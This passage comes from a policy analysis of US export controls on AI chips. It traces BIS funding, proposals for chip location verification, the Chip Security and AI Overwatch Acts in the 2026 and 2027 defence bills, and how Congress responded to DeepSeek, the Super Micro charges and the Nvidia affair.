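The House Appropriations Committee proposed the full amount. The Senate committee proposed an increase of only 10.5 per cent, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). The final figure was $235 million, according to a House Appropriations Committee summary. This was much closer to the Senate's figure and 23 per cent more than Congress had provided the year before. Trump signed the funding into law on 23 January 2026 (McPherson, *BIS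 and Customs Funding Appropriations*, 2026), a year after DeepSeek released R1.

The House China committee had also asked for more money in the first item of its DeepSeek report. But it published that report only about two weeks before the administration's request, and departments prepare their budgets over months. DeepSeek itself could have influenced the request. At his confirmation hearing in February, Kessler (2025) warned that China was catching up in AI, though he also named quantum computing, hypersonic weapons and aerospace.

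In June 2025 he told a House subcommittee how he would spend the increase, at a hearing titled "Export Controls and the AI Arms Race". BIS wanted to add nearly 200 enforcement agents in the United States, spend $6 million on specialised engineers, and raise the number of export control officers overseas from 12 to 30, according to Axios (2025).

A year later the administration asked for much more, $450 million in total. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that his agents had more cases and leads than they could handle. He asked to increase enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million, enforcement positions from 299 to 669, and enforcement officials overseas from 25 to 65. The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026) would provide the full $450 million.

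Even 25 officials are very few for the job. BIS made about 1,000 checks in 2021, and Fist and Grunewald proposed 460 random chip inspections a year. Together, these would require each official to make about 58 visits a year, in countries that may be thousands of kilometres apart. With 65 officials, each would make about 22.

Kessler reported that BIS's penalties had grown from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The three large settlements he named concerned chipmaking equipment, chip design software, and a mixture of electronics and vehicle software. AI chips came up in one criminal case, an indictment of three people over servers diverted through Southeast Asia. His prepared testimony mentioned neither DeepSeek nor location verification. In April, Lutnick had made the case to Congress partly on financial grounds, arguing that agents would bring in far more in fines than they cost,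 Roll Call reported.

Other evidence suggests that trade talks took priority. When Kessler testified in July 2026, BIS had added nobody to the Entity List for eight months, according to Legis1. As part of an agreement with China, it had also suspended for a year a rule that extended the list to blacklisted companies' affiliates. Members of both parties asked why BIS was not using its existing powers while requesting twice the funding.

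### Has BIS required chips to verify their location?

BIS had shown some interest under Biden, in its 2023 request for ideas about hardware features and the Diffusion Rule. The first sign of practical work under Trump came in August 2025, when Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers that they thought buyers might divert to China. These simple devices can catch careless smugglers, but they cover only shipments that officials already suspect, and anyone who finds one can throw it away.

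The officials in charge did not dispute that smuggling was a problem. Kessler called it "just a fact", according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Cotton and Huizenga also quoted him in a letter to Lutnick on 20 March 2026, after prosecutors had charged people linked to the server maker Super Micro with smuggling. In the letter, published in *Cotton, Huizenga to Lutnick* (Office of Sen. Tom Cotton, 2026), they asked the department to start implementing parts of the Chip Security Act without waiting for Congress, "including requiring technical anti-diversion solutions for advanced chips". They listed DeepSeek's reported use of Blackwells as one of several examples of diversion, but didn't mention V3 or R1.

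The department's later guidance, of 31 May, dealt with who needed a licence. Kessler did not mention checks made by the chip in July, in testimony to a committee on which Huizenga sits. The summary of the November rule does not mention them either, and lists licences, reporting and checks on customers' ownership as safeguards.

BIS uses Nvidia's location records in its audits, as Stanciuc reported. Nvidia itself requires foreign cloud companies to install the software, but this is not a licence condition.

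BIS could now make location checks a condition of export licences, because the November rule requires licences for the countries where the checks would be most useful. Some exporters would accept that condition. Richard Rudometkin, a vice president of International Computer Concepts, which sells servers in Malaysia, told Martin that if promising to use Nvidia's software helped customers get approved, "by all means, we're going to do it". CNAS proposed a similar arrangement in December 2024. Supporters can still ask for one, as BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

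### What became of the requests

The table covers the main requests in Warren and Hawley's February 2025 letter and the House China committee's April 2025 report, both of which cited DeepSeek as a reason for their requests. Congress, not the executive branch, was responsible for the outcomes on BIS funding, whistleblowers and government use of Chinese AI.

| Request | Made in | Result by December 2026 | What happened |
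|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict the H20 | February and April | Met and reversed | Licence required in April 2025; government agreed to approve sales in July |
| Strengthen the AI Diffusion Rule | February | Refused | BIS stopped enforcing it in May 2025 and removed it in November 2026 |
| Make companies identify their real customers | February and April | Partly met | November 2026 rule requires checks on ownership and some reporting |
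| Put the memory maker CXMT on the Entity List | February | Refused as of July 2026 | BIS had frozen new additions to the list |
| Tighten exports through Singapore and similar countries | April | Met | Licences required for five countries from November 2026, with an exemption for American-owned companies |
| Give BIS more money | April | Partly met | $235 million enacted for 2026, against $303 million requested |
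| Control remote access to chips | April | Partly met | November 2026 rule covers large amounts of computing power, with exceptions |
| Define sensitive AI models by what they can do | April | Refused | BIS removed its control on models' parameters in November 2026 |
| Require location verification for some licences | April | Partly met | White House plan favoured exploring it; Nvidia required it of foreign cloud companies |
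| Reward whistleblowers | April | Partly met | Senate passed a bill in May 2026 |
| Ban Chinese AI from government use | April | Partly met | Congress banned DeepSeek from defence and intelligence systems |

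## How the bill advanced in 2026

The Chip Security Act went ten months without a committee vote before getting one on 26 March 2026. A month earlier, its House sponsor, Bill Huizenga, had opened a hearing with news about DeepSeek. In the week before the vote, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling. That November, the Speaker of the House spoke of a growing consensus on chip limits, but by then Congress was reacting to a scandal at Nvidia.

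### Huizenga's opening remarks

On 24 February 2026 Huizenga chaired a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee hearing on export enforcement. He began by citing a Reuters story from the night before and told members that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on "illegally smuggled" Blackwell chips. This went further than Reuters' source, an official who had declined to explain how DeepSeek got the chips. The story can't have prompted the hearing, because House committees normally announce hearings at least a week ahead.

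Huizenga said his bill would ensure that DeepSeek "can never again use the black market" to get chips, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. No version of the bill could guarantee that, because a location check can't stop a shipment or flag chips that DeepSeek rents abroad.

He gave other examples of Chinese companies relying on American technology. He accused DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, of distilling American models, and said that one new Chinese model had identified itself as Claude. He also said that in 2024 Huawei had smuggled enough components from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make the equivalent of 1.5 million of its best AI chips. The US government learned of this only because a technology blog noticed it.

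The Chip Security Act would do nothing about distillation. It wouldn't have caught Huawei's components either, because they were parts for Huawei's own chips, not exported American chips. His best evidence for the bill was a Financial Times report that smugglers had brought more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China in three months. At $30,000 each, that would be about 33,000 chips, 16 times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. The real number is probably lower, since buyers pay extra on the black market.

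Huizenga called the DeepSeek story "only one of many". It was useful to him because it was a day old and linked a company his colleagues already knew to a problem they usually heard about in dollar totals. Two more members of Congress cosponsored the bill that week, one in each chamber.

### The Super Micro case and the committee vote

In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars to China, allegedly by diverting servers through Southeast Asia. One of them was a co-founder of Super Micro, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips.

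For the bill's supporters, this case was a better example than DeepSeek. Prosecutors had named defendants and would have to prove their allegations in court, while the claim about DeepSeek's Blackwells came from one anonymous official. The alleged scheme was also the kind that location checks are designed to detect.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March by 42 votes to 0, according to the conservative think tank American Compass. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, which is not counted. Both may be right, since committees often hold a voice vote and then a recorded one later in the day.

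People explained the vote differently:

- The House China committee presented the bill as a response to the concerns in its April 2025 report on DeepSeek, according to Asianet Newsable. It also cited the March charges and a November 2025 case in which prosecutors alleged smuggling through Thailand and Malaysia.
- Bloomberg Law reported that the effort had "gained new urgency" from the Super Micro indictment.
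- The Foreign Affairs Committee didn't mention DeepSeek or Super Micro in its announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Its chair, Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, spoke of Chinese espionage, theft and diversion, and of AI chips' role in the wars in Iran and Ukraine. Huizenga, who had opened with DeepSeek a month earlier, now stressed that the bill supported President Trump's AI Action Plan.

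The China committee had an interest in crediting its own report. The report helps explain why the committee's leaders, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, backed the bill in 2025, but not why Mast's committee voted eleven months later. The indictment fits the timing of that vote much better, but it probably came too late to shape the bill's text. Huizenga said the bill had benefited from the administration's technical advice and from industry feedback, which usually takes longer than a week to collect and incorporate.

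On 21 January, before the Blackwell story and the indictment, the same committee had approved a tougher bill, the AI Overwatch Act, by 42 votes to 2, so neither event is needed to explain the later vote's margin. Mast introduced the act in December 2025 as the administration moved to license sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. His draft would require the government to notify Congress before a company sold an adversary any chip at least as capable as the H20, much as it does for arms sales, according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). The version the committee approved would also ban sales of Blackwells to China for at least two years.

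The Star's *US lawmakers seek oversight of AI chip sales after Nvidia’s China win* (2026) described that bill as a response to Trump's H200 decision. The bill put Mast in open conflict with David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser. "You can advise him to sell H200 chips to China if you want," Mast wrote to Sacks, adding that he advised the opposite, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Since 42 members were willing to oppose the White House in January, it is no surprise that 42 backed a milder bill in March that its sponsors said carried out the president's own plan. The Super Micro case may have helped Huizenga get a date for the vote, but he probably already had the votes.

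### What happened to chip measures in the 2026 defence bill

Even if Congress passed the AI Overwatch Act as a standalone bill after the committee vote, Trump would probably veto it, according to The Star's *Trump’s decision to sell AI chips to China under pressure* (2026). Supporters of both bills therefore turned to the defence authorisation bill, which a president is much less likely to veto.

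Huizenga had earlier drafted the Chip Security Act as an amendment to the House's defence bill for fiscal year 2026, but it wasn't in the law that Trump signed in December 2025. There is little public information about why it was left out. More is known about the defeat of another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to countries of concern.

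The GAIN AI Act got further than Huizenga's amendment. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of its version of the defence bill, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Sacks had already urged senators to remove it, as Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025) reported that September. Nvidia also opposed it, and in December persuaded lawmakers to leave it out of the final bill, according to The Star. Although the Act had supporters in both parties, negotiators could drop it without a public vote.

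The same law included the two bans on DeepSeek's software. Nvidia had no reason to fight them, because they didn't affect its sales. By the end of 2025, alarm about DeepSeek had led Congress to name the company in a defence law, but supporters of chip limits couldn't use that alarm to overcome opposition from Nvidia and the White House.

### The 2027 defence bill

In June 2026, a coalition asked Congress to include five export control measures in the next defence bill. Its letter, published as FDD Action's *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (2026), argued that the United States was ahead in chips but that China could catch up through smuggling, rented computing power, weak allied controls and distillation.

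At the end of the month, Huizenga filed a new version of the Chip Security Act as an amendment to the House bill. It weakened the location requirement and added a yearly Pentagon report on how China's missile force uses AI, according to the U.S. House. The report made the measure a more obvious fit for a defence bill, but the amendment apparently never reached the floor. *H.R. 8800*, the House Republican Cloakroom's list of floor amendments, shows one from Huizenga, on sharing missile technology with Australia and Britain.

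Speaker Mike Johnson then tried to use the House defence bill to advance an unrelated elections bill. The procedural vote failed, delaying votes on more than 300 amendments, according to NOTUS's *Johnson’s Defense Bill Gamble Collapses*. ExchangeMonitor's *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached* (2026) reported that the House eventually passed the defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212, mostly along party lines.

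The chip bills did better in the Senate. On 14 July news broke that the manager's amendment would include the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. The Match Act would press American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. A manager's amendment is a package of changes that the senators in charge of a bill assemble and usually try to pass in a single vote. Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren had led the push to include the three bills. According to a press report republished by Banks's office (*Tech*, 2026), their inclusion suggested broad support among senior senators and the chamber's leaders.

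The same report described one concession in the Senate version of the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban Blackwell sales for 18 months instead of two years.

The Senate seems to have used the weaker House version of the Chip Security Act too. *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, Roll Call, 2026) describes mechanisms to verify whether chips have gone to countries of concern, which is close to the wording the House committee approved in March. The House text would let the commerce secretary accept audits instead of location verification, but supporters often make the bill sound stronger. In July, Rocco wrote in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, that exported chips would have to be "equipped with location-verification mechanisms".

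The package then got stuck for reasons unrelated to chips. On the day the news broke, Senate Democrats voted against starting debate on the defence bill because they opposed the Iran war and the bill's cost. When the House passed its version later that month, the Senate's was still stalled, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). In mid-November the manager's amendment was still a proposal.

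### The Nvidia affair

In early November 2026, news organisations reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive at the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. US authorities suspect her of spying for China, which Beijing denies. They also suspect Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, of helping China get restricted chips. On 8 November, Jensen Huang admitted to an affair. He resigned on 12 November, but Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later.

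Supporters of the chip bills reacted at once. On 9 November, Warren and Banks called on Congress to pass "key bills like the AI Overwatch Act" as part of the defence bill. Bill Foster, the House's main advocate of location checks, noted that the Chip Security Act had already cleared its committee unanimously and said it was time to "get it across the finish line", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026).

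Party leaders joined in later that week, though most wanted investigations. John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, supported an inquiry into Huang's influence on chip policy. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, asked what the administration had done when it learned of the relationship, and his House counterpart, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted a classified briefing. Speaker Johnson came closest to backing legislation. He favoured limiting China's access to advanced chips and saw a "developing consensus in Congress" for it, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Johnson has a lot of control over which bills the House votes on, but he didn't commit to any particular one in these remarks.

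Reuters reported that some Chinese companies were trying to rent Nvidia chips outside China because they feared Washington would soon restrict remote access as well. A fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would help the Commerce Department restrict such access.

On 3 December Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee, where Cotton's Chip Security Act had been pending since May 2025. The committee's chair, Tim Scott, told Huang that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut", according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). Scott's opening statement covered smuggling, middlemen in third countries and remote access, but not DeepSeek. The same day, he signalled support for the chip bills for the first time. Politico, quoted by Political Wire, called this a "significant endorsement"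 of the measures that committee members wanted in the defence bill.

In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang told the senators that he had never given Alice Huang sensitive or confidential information and hadn't believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips. He said that no company could stop smuggling alone, that Nvidia would comply with whatever policy the government set, and that America should always get the most advanced chips first. A year earlier, Nvidia had worked to defeat the GAIN AI Act, which would have required companies to put American buyers first.

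### Who was still opposed in December

A former congressional staff member who had dealt with Nvidia for months told Reuters that the company was considered the biggest opponent of the Chip Security and AI Overwatch Acts. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include Nvidia, also opposed them, arguing that they could make American companies less competitive and complicate export policy.

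In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Todd Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman from Kansas, objected to the use of the defence bill and called for a version without measures that would harm the AI chip industry. He has a fair procedural point, since a senator who dislikes one part of a manager's amendment may have to accept it to get the rest. But supporters could reply that a House committee had debated and approved versions of all three bills in the open, while the GAIN AI Act's opponents got it removed in private.

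The White House had taken no public position on the bills in July and still wouldn't comment on them in November. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation called getting its support "the hurdle these bills need to clear", but thought the scandal would make it damaging for Trump to side with Nvidia.

Trump remained close to Huang. Mollman and Feldman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* that Trump called Huang twice while Huang was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return. Meanwhile, senior White House officials were discussing whether to push out Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, two people told Reuters. The Banking Committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he didn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

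Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected Trump to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wanted money for the military and the Iran war. The chip measures would benefit only if they were still in the bill when it reached him. The GAIN AI Act did not reach him, and the White House could again ask negotiators to drop a provision without threatening a veto. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, saw up to a 65 per cent chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass, according to Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026). He expected a deal in which Trump kept Huang at Nvidia and Congress gained more control over chip exports.

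In early December the Chip Security Act was still not law. Rehman wrote in November that lawmakers were negotiating it as part of the defence bill and would probably release the final text in December. If they leave it out, its supporters will have very little time to pass it another way before the Act lapses on 3 January 2027, when control of Congress changes hands.

### Comparing the five events

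| Event | First response in Congress | What members asked for | What chairs and leaders did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash in Nvidia's shares over DeepSeek, 27 January 2025 | House letter and Senate questions after two days | H20 limits, stricter licensing and bans on DeepSeek's software; location checks after 11 weeks | China committee leaders called for location checks; Congress banned DeepSeek's software from some agencies |
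| Trump's H200 decision, 8 December 2025 | AI Overwatch Act after 11 days | Congressional review of chip sales and a ban on selling Blackwells to China | Mast sponsored the bill and his committee approved it after six weeks |
| Report that DeepSeek used Blackwells, 23 February 2026 | Huizenga's remarks the next day | Chip Security Act | Huizenga, a subcommittee chair, promoted his own bill |
| Super Micro charges, March 2026 | Letter from Cotton and Huizenga within days | Chip Security Act, with Commerce starting on parts of it at once | Mast's committee approved the bill about a week later |
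| Nvidia affair, November 2026 | Statement from Warren and Banks one day after Huang's admission | Passage of chip bills already proposed for the defence bill | Johnson backed limits; Scott endorsed the bills after 25 days |

Members of Congress first responded within days to nearly every event, so their speed is a poor measure of how much each event mattered. Their legislative options changed much more. After the crash in January 2025, nobody had a bill on location checks, and Cotton didn't introduce one for another 101 days. By November 2026, a bill had passed a House committee unanimously and was part of the Senate's package.

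The November response looks stronger than it would have been without lawmakers' earlier work. If the Nvidia scandal had broken in January 2025, they would probably have demanded investigations and stricter licensing, much as they did over DeepSeek. Some of the members who did that earlier work, including Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi, had taken up location checks because of DeepSeek.

A location check best fits the Super Micro case. It fits the Nvidia affair less well because it would not detect an executive's personal relationship, though it might help establish whether Megaspeed moved its chips. The affair mattered more because it weakened the bills' main opponent. Moolenaar said that Huang had been one of the strongest opponents of export controls and that the affair "shines a whole new light on that discussion".

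DeepSeek did less damage to Nvidia's influence in 2025 than in 2026. The H800 sales had been legal, and Nvidia could still defeat the GAIN AI Act that December. In November 2026, 22 days after Huang's admission, Nvidia ordered foreign cloud companies to use its location software, though no law required the order.

Senators put the Chip Security Act in their defence package in July 2026, the step that brought it closest to becoming law. This step, which isn't in the table, came nearly four months after the Super Micro charges and four months before the Nvidia scandal. By then, Banks, Warren and outside groups had been pressing for the bill for months.
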